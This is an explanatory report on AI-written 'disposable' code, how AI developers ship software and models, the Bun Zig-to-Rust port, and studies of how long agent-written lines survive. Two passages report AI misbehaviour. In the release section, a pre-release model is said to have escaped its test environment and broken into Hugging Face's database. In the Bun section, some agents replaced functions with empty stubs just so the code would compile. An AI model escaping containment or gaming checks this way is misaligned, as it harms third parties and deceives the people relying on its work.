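# Disposable Code, Rapid Iteration and the Release Practices of AI Developers

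## Code, models and what it means to ship each

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic make two kinds of thing. They write ordinary software, for example the chat windows and programming tools through which people use AI. They also train models, the large mathematical objects that generate the text, images and actions inside that software. To ship either one is to put a new version into users' hands. A common description of how these companies work is that everything there moves fast and little of it lasts. That description runs together three separate claims:

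1. Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with limited human direction) produce code that people soon throw away.
2. AI companies rewrite their own products constantly.
3. AI companies release new models quickly.

Accounts of throwaway code are easy to find. In NPR's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), the software engineer Colton Voege praises AI for making small tools that are used once and discarded, though he has seen no lasting gain in his own efficiency. A developer who blogs as Ayende describes two such tools in *The best code is the one you shift+delete* and says he never read the code of either. Vincent Quigley, of the software company Sanity, writes about discarding drafts in *First attempt will be 95% garbage*. He throws away nearly all of an agent's first attempt at a task and about half of its second, and begins refining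 at the third. These accounts concern private tools and rough drafts, not code that customers depend on.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has said that the product is rewritten so constantly that no part of it existed six months earlier. As for models, the analyst firm Constellation Research wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases.

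Each of the claims can be true without the others. A company might discard prototypes every day and keep the core of its product for a decade, and neither habit would determine how often it releases a model.

### What code is and what a model is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines source code as the human-readable instructions, written in a programming language, that determine how a program operates. *Does code quality even matter anymore?*, from the programming blog Code Simplicity, gives a one-line example, `print("Hello World")`. Someone who doesn't know the language can guess what this line does and see which word to change to make the greeting "Hi". In assembly, a notation close to the machine's own operations, the same program is a list of steps whose purpose the reader has to work out.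 Larger programs are also harder to read. A web browser has so many possible behaviours that people and AI models can understand it only part by part.

Developers train a model rather than writing it as they write code. They set up a network of simple processing units, feed it examples, and run an algorithm that adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the outputs improve. These strengths are numbers called *weights*, and a trained model is for practical purposes a very large file of them. An engineer can open the file, but no entry in it corresponds to an instruction such as "say Hi". Bengio and colleagues judge that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. To change what a model does, its developers train it further or alter the software around it.

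The software around a model is called *scaffolding*, or a harness. It includes the prompts, tools, interface and memory that turn the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and filters. Claude Code is scaffolding around Anthropic's models. Users see a single product, so when something goes wrong, they can't easily tell whether the problem is in the model or the scaffolding.

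### One code change, from idea to users

Anyone at Spotify with an idea can have a working prototype in an hour or two, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify's chief architect. The *Q&A* also puts the AI-written share of the company's proposed code changes at 73%. These are a vendor's figures, since Anthropic sells the AI tool involved.

The step between a prototype and its users is the *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review and then merge into the project or reject. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes the process. A developer prepares the change on a separate copy of the project and proposes it. Reviewers compare the old and new lines and comment on particular ones. Automated tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones, show whether anything has broken. The developer responds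 and revises, and then somebody merges the change. GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that a missing approval can block the merge.

Coding agents have helped AI developers produce a great deal of code. OpenAI reports in *Harness engineering* that three of its engineers, directing the company's agent Codex, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day, in a project that had reached about a million lines. The research group Epoch AI studied contributions to Codex's own repository and found that on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This figure is rough because the time estimates came from three AI models.

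Review has not sped up in the same way. Cherny told NPR that an engineer should review every line. According to Futurism's *A Grim Truth Is Emerging in Employers' AI Experiments*, junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon must now get a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon introduced this requirement after outages at its online shop that such changes may have contributed to.

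*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a change that Anthropic made to Claude Code in spring 2026, from its design to the problems that followed its release. To save users money, the software was meant to delete the model's old reasoning from the record once when someone resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The change passed several human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff before its release on 26 March. But a bug made the software delete the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps. Users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

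Engineers then needed more than a week to find the cause, because the fault arose only in stale sessions and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The engineers shipped a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the release. Another change took longer to undo, although nothing in the code had broken. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. Users preferred the slower, better answers, and the company restored the old default on 7 April.

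To many users, all this looked like a model getting worse. Willison (2026), an independent developer, pointed out that the faults were in the harness, Claude Code, and not in the models. Software that called the same models directly did not have these problems.

Gaining confidence in replacement code takes longer than writing it, which may take only hours. Ayende argues in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* that old code has value you can't see by reading it. Even if an AI wrote it, people have since reviewed and tested it, and it has worked in real use under load. Anyone who deletes it and generates a new version has to establish that confidence again.

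### One model, from training to retirement

To build a model, developers first collect, clean and filter data. They then begin *pre-training*, the first and by far the most demanding stage of computation, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

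OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, in what it called its largest training run, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). How long the run took is less clear. The unofficial tracking page *GPT 6*, on LifeArchitect.ai, estimates that training started around January and pre-training ended around July.

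*Post-training* makes the raw model usable. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good ones. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They save *checkpoints*, versions of the model at particular points in its training, so that they can go back to an earlier state or compare two stages. Each checkpoint is a complete copy of the model, and OpenAI's system card for Astra lists checkpoint encryption among the company's security measures.

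The next stage is *internal deployment*, when the developer's employees use the model for practical work, often well before any public release. OpenAI holds a safety review before a model enters this stage and another before it leaves. The company also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before anyone could begin using it internally. This stage carries more risk than "internal" suggests, because employees can give a model access to the open internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 notes in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

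A model can do damage outside the company before the public has used it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a pre-release model, together with versions of the already public GPT-5.6 Sol with their guardrails removed, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* treats the episode as internal deployment gone wrong, but under OpenAI's own later definitions it belongs to the research stage, because the models were taking a test rather than doing anyone's work. In either case the harm came before release, and when OpenAI announced Astra's capabilities on 1 September, its officials accordingly spoke of extra safety layers during development as well as at launch, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

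Pre-deployment evaluation overlaps with all of this. Staff test what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Under the rules OpenAI described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, an internal advisory group reads one report on dangerous capabilities and another on safeguards, then recommends to the leadership whether to deploy. The developer publishes the results in a *system card*, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to Astra's card, for instance, the model can use the right tools to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

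Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber ability. The first customers got access on 3 September, 27 days later. Outside scrutiny can take longer. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months with access to selected checkpoints, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Their work covers training and internal use, and is not a test for any one launch.

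In a *staged release*, the developer adds users in steps, with a check between steps. OpenAI first limited Astra to businesses, which could use the time to fix weaknesses in their own systems. Paying ChatGPT subscribers were to get access later. Semafor, in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), likened the initial limit to Anthropic's restricted release of its model Mythos.

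After release, developers watch how people use the model and update it by further fine-tuning, without repeating pre-training. Bengio and colleagues' list of stages ends there and does not include retirement. A developer can switch off access to a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published for download. Other developers may also have trained smaller models on the retired model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and those models stay in use.

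| | Code | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | An hour or two for a prototype; review and testing come on top | Weeks or months of pre-training; hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system |
| Can a person read and check it? | Yes, line by line, though a large program only in parts | No; people test its behaviour |
| How does a fault show itself? | A failed test, an outage or complaints, which engineers can trace to particular lines | Unwanted behaviour in tests or in use, with no line to trace it to |
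| Can developers replace it? | Yes, with a new version that needs checking afresh | Yes, at great cost; they cannot recall published weights or undo what the model has done |

Scaffolding has traits of both code and models. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the text that the product sends to the model with each request. It told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and its remarks between steps to 25. Such an instruction takes little effort to write, and anyone can read it. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no problem. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. They removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for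 every change to that prompt.

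## Disposable code: what the phrase means and the reasoning behind it

Disposable code is code that developers write in the expectation that they will soon delete or regenerate it, and so do not plan to maintain. Engineers use the phrase for at least four different things:

1. A prototype is a trial version that developers build to find out whether an idea works. They never intend customers to use it.
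2. A single-use script is a small program that does one job once.
3. A regenerated module is a part of a larger program that developers delete and have an agent write again, while the tests around it stay the same.
4. Short-lived product code serves customers, but its developers expect to replace it within months.

Cherny's team makes many prototypes. He told Lightcone (2026), a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator, that the small animation showing that Claude Code is busy has gone through perhaps 50 to 100 versions, about 80% of which never shipped. He said an engineer can now build 20 prototypes in a couple of hours, compared with about three in two weeks using older design tools.

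Single-use scripts often do work that nobody would otherwise have done. To diagnose a database problem, Ayende needed to line up events across a compressed log of 25 to 30 megabytes. He showed an agent the first ten rows, asked for a script to summarise the rest, and had a readable table in under a minute. After a few more rounds, he found that several versions of the customer's application kept overwriting one another's indexes. He could have written the script himself in two or three hours, but he thinks doing so would hardly have been worth the trouble.

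The guide to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, lets developers discard tests of a module's internal pieces when they regenerate the module, but requires them to keep the tests at its boundary, because the rest of the system relies on what those tests check. Any new version has to pass these boundary tests, which check that the whole works from end to end, that certain properties always hold, and that it copes with heavy load.

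Claude Code is the best-known case of short-lived product code, but plenty of product code is meant to last much longer. In the same week as the log script, which he wrote with an agent's help, Ayende also used an agent to help rework how his company's database runs a type of query. He expects the query code to stay in the product for a decade or two, and he went over every line.

### What a deleted script leaves behind

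Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a script to merge duplicate customer accounts in a live database. The script runs once, for four seconds, and the engineer deletes it. By the definition above, it was disposable code. But it matched accounts by email address, so it also merged the accounts of couples who share one, and the billing system now processes each merged account as valid. Separating them requires a backup and an exact record of what the script did, and the engineer deleted the best record when they deleted the script.

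So the definition covers the code but not its effects. *Single-Use Software*, an essay in favour of throwaway scripts, addresses this with a "state rule", under which a script stops being disposable once it writes to lasting storage that anything else reads, even if it runs only once. The engineer can still delete such a script, but it needs the same care before it runs as code that will stay.

Throwaway scripts don't get that care by default, because most companies review code when it enters a shared repository and these scripts never enter one. The essay recommends limiting what a script can reach by giving it credentials that expire quickly, running it in isolation and monitoring its outgoing traffic. These limits work even if nobody reads the code. But they would not have protected the couples' accounts, because that script needed access to those accounts.

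The same distinction applies to models. OpenAI could delete the pre-release model that broke into Hugging Face's database, but that would not undo the break-in.

A script meant to run once may be run again, then scheduled, and eighteen months later other systems may depend on it even though it has no tests and no owner. *Single-Use Software* suggests treating a script as a proper tool when someone uses it for the third time, when a second person starts using it, or when it begins to run unattended.

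### Who calls code disposable, and on what grounds

Cherny's remark that no part of Claude Code was around six months earlier comes from the *Lightcone* podcast episode that Y Combinator released on 17 February 2026 as *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (2026). A second, automatically generated transcript has the same sentence. Some reports of the interview add that 80% of the code was less than a couple of months old. An interviewer proposed that figure in a question, and Cherny agreed. Neither statement is backed by a published line count.

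Willison (2025) reproduces Cherny's tally of his own work for the thirty days up to late December 2025. Cherny made 259 pull requests containing 497 commits (saved sets of changes), with about 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed. Claude Code wrote all of it. The codebase grew by only about 2,000 lines, which fits Cherny's description of constant rewriting. But the tally doesn't record how old the removed lines were. Version-control software normally counts an edited line as one removal and one addition, so he might have replaced year-old code or revised last week's code five times. Only a study that tracks individual lines can distinguish between these cases.

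Some of the product has lasted. Claude Code began in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, because that took the least work to build. A year before the interview, Cherny would have expected the terminal to last three months, but it was still in use when he was interviewed, even if the code behind it was new.

Cherny expects code to be short-lived mainly because new models wipe out the gains from scaffolding, which he said can improve a model's performance in some area by perhaps 10 to 20%. A team can rebuild the scaffolding for the new model, or skip the work and wait for the next one. This software can be very simple. Cherny wrote plan mode, in which Claude Code discusses a task before writing anything, in about 30 minutes on a Sunday night. It adds a sentence to the prompt asking the model not to code yet, and he expects to drop it once models can judge for themselves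 when to plan. He similarly advises users to delete their file of standing instructions for Claude Code if it gets too long, and to put a line back only where the model goes wrong without it.

The 10 to 20% is a rule of thumb from someone with long experience of one product, and he offered no measurements for it.

In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison points out that a few hundred lines of clean, tested code used to take most developers a day or more, and that many engineering habits developed because of this. Teams plan and estimate at length to avoid wasting coding time, and individual developers ask whether a tidier function is worth another hour. He suggests that whenever developers feel that something isn't worth building, they should set an agent to work on it anyway, since at worst they waste some computation.

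In a February 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described accepting every change an agent proposed without reading it, and asking for random changes until a bug went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". By December he was making a broader claim in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025), which calls code "discardable after single use" and describes how he built whole apps just to find a single bug. His examples are still mostly private tools and quick demonstrations.

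Kiro's guide applies the idea to products. According to the guide, a team can now get close to a finished version in two weeks, and start again if it realises it has built the wrong thing. This is a vendor's view, since Amazon sells the agent that would do the rebuilding, just as Anthropic sells the one that rewrites Claude Code. Their engineers have direct experience and may be right, but both companies earn more when customers generate more code.

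### The argument from cost

Put together, these grounds make an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Writing code with an agent costs almost nothing.
2. Models improve fast, so today's code will soon be worse than what a new model could write, or will do a job that the new model no longer needs done.
3. Therefore maintaining old code often costs more than replacing it.

An invented example shows where the conclusion holds. Suppose that upkeep of an old module will take 200 hours of engineers' time over the next few years. A rewrite has three costs. Someone has to write the new version, check that it works, and rediscover the fixes that the old version had picked up over the years. Rewriting is cheaper when

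writing + checking + rediscovery < upkeep.

| | Writing | Checking | Rediscovery | Total hours | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write by hand | 400 | 60 | 50 | 510 | Keep the old code |
| An agent writes; checking is easy | 10 | 60 | 50 | 120 | Rewrite |
| An agent writes; checking is hard | 10 | 200 | 50 | 260 | Keep the old code |

The agent cuts writing from 400 hours to 10, which is enough to reverse the decision when checking takes 60 hours. With these numbers, a rewrite is worthwhile if checking takes less than 140 hours. If writing took no time, that limit would rise only to 150. Once writing takes only 10 hours, reducing it further hardly matters, and the decision depends on checking and rediscovery, which the first premise leaves out.

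The example also favors the rewrite, because it includes no upkeep for the new code and keeps the old code's upkeep at 200 hours even though agents speed up writing. Cherny's own experience suggests that agents can speed up maintenance too. He was hunting for a memory leak in Claude Code by hand when a colleague asked Claude Code to look for it, and Claude Code found it first. If agents cut the old module's upkeep to 100 hours, keeping it would take less time than even the 120-hour rewrite.

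The second premise is well supported as far as it concerns models. *November Inflection* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, dates a turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Its author stopped writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades. Whether better models make old code obsolete depends on what the code is for. Plan mode makes up for a weakness in the model, so it is no longer needed once that weakness is gone. A payroll program applies tax rules, and a better model does not change those rules. The model might write a neater payroll program, but the company already has one that pays people correctly.

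### Why code that has been in use is worth more

Joel Spolsky's *Things You Should Never Do*, the best-known warning against rewrites, is more than 25 years old. It is about the browser company Netscape, which had rewritten its product from scratch. Ayende thinks the article applies fully to coding agents, since a rewrite gives up the confidence gained from using the old code.

Some of what the old code has been proven to do appears in no specification. Ayende cites Hyrum's Law, a programmers' maxim that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers promised. One customer's software may rely on the order of items in a file, and another's on a certain request being quick. Neither customer would think to mention it, and a rewrite that follows the documentation exactly could still break both programs. In the example above,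 this makes checking take longer and rediscovery less certain, because engineers can't look for a dependency they have never heard of.

Rewriting code can also discard the decisions behind it. Ayende imagines spending a week with an agent getting a feature to behave exactly as required, then returning six months later to make a small change. If the agent rewrites everything from scratch, it loses the week's guidance, which he considers far more valuable than the code. *Single-Use Software* describes a smaller loss of the same kind. If five engineers each generate their own script to compare two spreadsheets, a sixth engineer's script will contain none of the fixes that the first five needed.

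Willison accepts that writing code takes little effort, but says that good code still takes work. By good code he means code that somebody has confirmed works, that solves the right problem, handles errors sensibly, stays simple, and comes with tests and up-to-date documentation. Agents can help with most of this, but a developer has to make sure it happens. Willison (2026) describes adding whole features without reviewing how they worked, and getting lost in his own projects. Each feature made the next harder to reason about, until he could no longer decide with confidence where to take a project. The designer Matt Webb, quoted in Willison (2025), calls unreviewed AI code "Great for prototyping, bad for foundations".

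Ayende's objection applies to regenerated modules and short-lived product code, and it gets stronger the longer people have used them. Prototypes and single-use scripts are exempt because they have no customers who depend on their quirks and no years of fixes to lose. Ayende happily throws these away without reading them.

### The Bun port: what a test suite contributes

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner replaced all 535,496 lines of Bun's working Zig code in 11 days by having AI agents port them to another language, Rust. Bun, which Sumner created, runs JavaScript outside the browser and also installs and tests JavaScript packages. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner explains how he did the port and discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works at Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of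 its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the job.

The port began as a prototype. When people objected to early versions, Sumner replied in a comment that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely" (quoted in *Rust on My Bun*). He wanted to see what a working version would be like.

Sumner tried it because Bun kept having memory faults. In Zig, programmers have to state when the program should release memory it no longer needs, and Bun was releasing memory twice, using it after release or failing to release it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, and Rust releases much of the memory automatically. Sumner agreed with the old wisdom that "rewrites are a terrible idea". He estimated that a rewrite would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time for other fixes or features, and says the team would never have done it.

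He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and they turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then ported three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. When the agents finished writing, none of the code worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

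Bun's test suite made it possible to go from there to a working program. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the same ones could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux they make more than 1.3 million checks. The agents used the failures as a list of things to fix, and Sumner used the results to tell when they had finished. Checking that the code compiled would not have been enough, because some agents, when told to get it to compile, replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins that compile but do nothing. Two days after the first full automated run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the port without skipping or deleting any tests.

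In a Fortune article about Cherny's work, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Cherny gave a shorter figure of six days. The two figures probably measure different things. Sumner announced in *Bun Runtime Rewritten in Rust* that 99.8% of the tests passed on one type of Linux system, and promised a full account later. According to Willison (2026), he had been promising that account since 9 May, six days after the start on 3 May. Sumner spent the remaining five days on the last failures and the other systems, so eleven days is the better figure for the whole port. Lichtenberg also names a different model, Opus 4.8, but Sumner's account is safer to rely on because he did the work.

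The port passed every test but still had faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. One line of Zig both carried out a step and checked that it had succeeded. The matching Rust line runs only in the developers' own test builds, so the version that users received skipped the step, and a feature that refreshes web pages during development broke for some projects. Elsewhere, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects hit. *Single-Use Software* quotes the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, who says that tests "catch what you anticipated" and that other faults show up in production.

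Gaining confidence in the port took longer than writing it. Sumner writes that when he merged the rewrite, he was ready to commit to it but not to release it. The team then ran 11 rounds of security review and tested Bun's parsers with generated input around the clock. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed on 19 July that Claude Code was using it. Sixty-six days after the merge, Bun's own users could still get it only through a channel for early test versions.

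Sumner counts 128 bugs that the rewrite fixes, and in one test of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. The computing for the rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Finishing the rewrite in 11 days also helped because the original program hardly changed in that time, a benefit the cost example leaves out. Gergely explains in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that rewrites by hand overrun because other engineers keep adding features to the original during the rewrite, and the new version has to catch up. A nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

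Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the feat if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will go. Few projects have all of these. Lichtenberg similarly points out that Sumner was working on a program he created and knows better than anyone.

Ayende calls it "a short trip to madness" to have one agent write code and another review it. Sumner did more or less this, although he also read a lot of the code himself. Ayende objects that somebody still has to specify exactly what the system should do. Bun's agents had two such specifications, the tests and the old code. They translated the Zig files one by one and kept the structure, which preserved years of small fixes and at least one old bug. An agent that regenerates a module from a written description has no old code to copy,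 so it loses any fix that neither the description nor the tests cover.

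## Whether AI-written code is in fact replaced sooner

Cherny's account of Claude Code covers one product and includes no line counts. Public code allows a wider check, because version-control software records when each line was added and which later change altered or removed it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) uses these records to test what it calls the disposable code hypothesis, that projects merge code from coding agents quickly and then modify or delete it soon afterwards.

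The hypothesis comes from a report by GitClear, a firm that analyses code changes. GitClear examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. It reported that churn, the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them, rose as AI coding assistants spread. But this correlation doesn't show that AI wrote the lines people were revising. The period also ends more than a year before OpenAI released Codex, in May 2025. A better test would identify the lines that agents wrote and track how long they last.

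The earlier definition of disposable code is based on what its developers expect to happen to it. The hypothesis is about what actually happens, which can differ, for example when a developer deletes a line they meant to keep for years.

### How to measure the life of a line

Averaging the lifetimes of only the lines that have disappeared gives too low a figure, because the longest-lived lines are still there when the data end. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026), a study of 120 public repositories by an independent researcher, finds that this method leaves out three quarters of the lines.

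Survival analysis includes lines that have not yet been changed or deleted. Rahman and colleagues measure a line's life from when its pull request enters the project's main branch until the *event*, the first later commit that deletes the line or changes even one character of it. Lines with no event by 31 December 2025 are *censored*, meaning they are known only to have lasted at least until that date.

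A small invented example shows how censored lines count. Take ten lines, each followed from the day of its merge. On day 20 a developer changes one of them, so 90% remain. On day 160 the data end for three lines that joined the project late. On day 200 a developer changes one of the six lines still under observation, and five sixths of those remain. The estimated share of lines that survive past day 200 is

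0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75.

Counting the three censored lines as permanent survivors would have given 80%, and leaving them out would have given 71%. Repeating the multiplication at every event produces the *survival curve*, which starts at 100% and steps down over time.

Researchers often compare two curves using the *hazard ratio*. The hazard is the rate at which developers change lines that nobody has yet touched. Suppose they change 10 of every 1,000 untouched human-written lines in some week. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for agent code means they change 8 of every 1,000 untouched agent-written lines that week, and a ratio of 1.5 means they change 15. The disposable code hypothesis therefore predicts a ratio above 1.

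Busy projects change all their code faster than quiet ones. If people used agents mostly in busy projects, agent-written code would look short-lived whatever its quality. Rahman and colleagues therefore compare agent-written lines only with human-written lines in the same repository.

### What happened to 648,959 lines

They started from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. They kept established projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people. They excluded third-party libraries and machine-generated files because projects replace these in bulk. This left 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, which added 648,959 lines.

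The study splits the agents into two groups. GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are *supervised assistants*, which work on tasks that a developer starts and reviews. The second group is Devin alone, which its maker offers as an autonomous software engineer that can take on whole tasks from a team. The table gives the hazard ratios relative to human code, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

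| | Every pull request counts equally | Every line counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Supervised assistants | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.71) |

The main analysis, in the left-hand column, goes against the hypothesis. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of agent-written lines and 34.5% of human-written lines. None of the differences in the right-hand column is significant.

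A one-character edit does not amount to a replacement, so Rahman and colleagues also measured how long it took developers to change larger shares of a file or of a block of added lines, from a quarter of the lines to all of them. Agent code took longer to reach every threshold, with ratios from 0.80 to 0.86.

In the first 14 days, agent and human lines change at practically the same rate, with a hazard ratio of 1.01 for all agents. This is the window GitClear uses, and the one where evidence for the hypothesis should be strongest. Within that time, developers had modified 8.3% of the supervised assistants' lines, 9.6% of human lines and 12.0% of Devin's. Agent lines change at a lower rate than human lines only later, with a hazard ratio of 0.85 up to day 90 and 0.65 after that. Over the first 90 days, an agent line stays unmodified for an average of only 0.8 days longer than a human line,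 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the later gap may not be due to the agents. Lines in test files change less often than other lines, and 35.6% of the supervised assistants' lines are in test files, compared with 24.1% of human lines. Differences between the files that agents and people work on, including how often those files had changed recently, account for about a quarter of the gap.

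Timing may matter too. Half of the supervised assistants' pull requests went in after 18 June 2025, and half of the human ones after 9 April, so the two groups' later months fall in different parts of the year. Comparing only code that entered the same repository in the same month raised the supervised assistants' ratio to 0.96 (interval 0.74 to 1.24). This estimate is rough because few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month. It weakens the claim that agent code lasts longer, but doesn't support the claim that agent code is disposable.

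### The same code, 91% or 1% modified

The choice between the table's two columns can reverse a result. Rahman and colleagues give an example with 100 human pull requests in one repository. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. Each of the other 99 adds 10 lines that nobody ever changes, 990 lines in all.

If every line counts equally, developers have modified 10,000 of 10,990 lines, or 91%, and the code looks short-lived. To count every pull request equally, the analyst weights each line by one divided by the number of lines in its pull request. The 10,000 reformatted lines, all from one pull request out of 100, then make up only 1% of the weighted total.

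Both figures are correct, but the 91% describes the average line and the 1% describes the average contribution. The first may well be useful to somebody budgeting for maintenance. The second seems more relevant to the disposable code hypothesis, because a single decision to reformat or drop a feature can change thousands of lines at once.

The real data contain a similar case in the other direction. Developers later modified only 4.8% of the 36,537 lines that Devin added to the pdfme project in one pull request. Those lines make up about 42% of all the Devin lines in the study, so Devin's line-level modification rate depends heavily on that pull request.

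### Eighty-eight versions of one comparison

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalyzed the same pull requests in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to see how many other choices matter this much. They list nine choices that every such study has to make, including how to track a line, which files to keep, what to count, what qualifies as a modification and how to calculate the uncertainty. They combined the choices that affect survival into 88 versions of the comparison, 44 for the supervised assistants and 44 for Devin.

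Tracking a line of code by its position in the file is a mistake, because inserting a new line at the top moves every line below it down and may make those lines look changed. When one author checked 299 lines by hand, about 36% of the modifications this method reported were real. A method that recognises a line after it moves was right about 99% of the time.

Keeping generated files in the analysis is nearly as bad. Developers appear to have modified 46.5% of human-written lines when those files are included and 25.0% when they are excluded. Most of the difference comes from one bundled file.

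The choices affect the size of the result for the supervised assistants but rarely its direction. Their code lasts longer than human code in 24 of the 44 versions, shows no significant difference in 19, and changes sooner in one, which uses the unreliable position method. Copilot accounts for most of the longer survival. Its lines are about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories, whereas Codex, Cursor and Claude Code show no statistically significant difference.

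For Devin, the choice of method can reverse the result. In comparisons across all repositories, the hazard ratio is 0.90 if every line counts once, 1.19 if every pull request does, and 1.56 if every *hunk* (a block of consecutive added lines) does. Leaving out the one large pdfme contribution raises the per-line ratio to 1.42.

How uncertainty is calculated matters even more. Lines in one repository tend to change together, since a single commit can alter thousands of them, so 10,000 lines provide much less information than 10,000 unrelated observations would. If every line is treated as independent, 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories show Devin's code changing sooner than human code. Allowing for links between lines in the same pull request reduces this to 9, and allowing for links between lines in the same repository reduces it to 3. Randomly shuffling the labels "Devin" and "human"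 among the pull requests produced three such results often enough that the remaining 3 could be due to chance.

None of the 22 versions of the within-repository comparison detects a difference between Devin's code and human code. This is weak evidence that developers change both at the same rate, because only 31 repositories contain both. The comparison could reliably detect a difference only if developers changed Devin's lines at more than three times the rate of human-written lines, or less than a third of it.

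### Why other studies disagree

Two other studies were less favourable to agent code. Rahman and colleagues report that Xia and Miller followed lines in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found that developers replaced agent code at about the same rate as human code (a hazard ratio of 1.11, not significant), but replaced it more often to fix defects (a hazard ratio of 1.49). Popescu and colleagues followed the first commit of each pull request for up to three weeks and found that human commits kept all their added lines more often than the commits of any agent they studied, though the differences were small.

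Rahman and colleagues ran approximate versions of both designs on their own data. Xia and Miller's overall result held up, with a ratio of 0.92 that is again not significant. The corrective result depended on the method used to identify fixes. The ratio was 0.68 with simple keyword rules and 1.37 when AI models read the changes, and neither figure is significant.

One commit in the lingo.dev project shows how keywords mislead. Its title begins with "fix:", so the rules count it as a repair, but it restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to satisfy an automatic style check. Of those 128 changes, 111 altered only names, values or formatting.

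The re-analysis doesn't refute Xia and Miller's finding, and agent code may still need more repairs. Their classifier agreed very closely with hand labels on 100 commits, much better than the keyword rules in the re-analysis did, and the ratio of 1.37 is in the same direction as theirs. Their data also run five months further into 2026.

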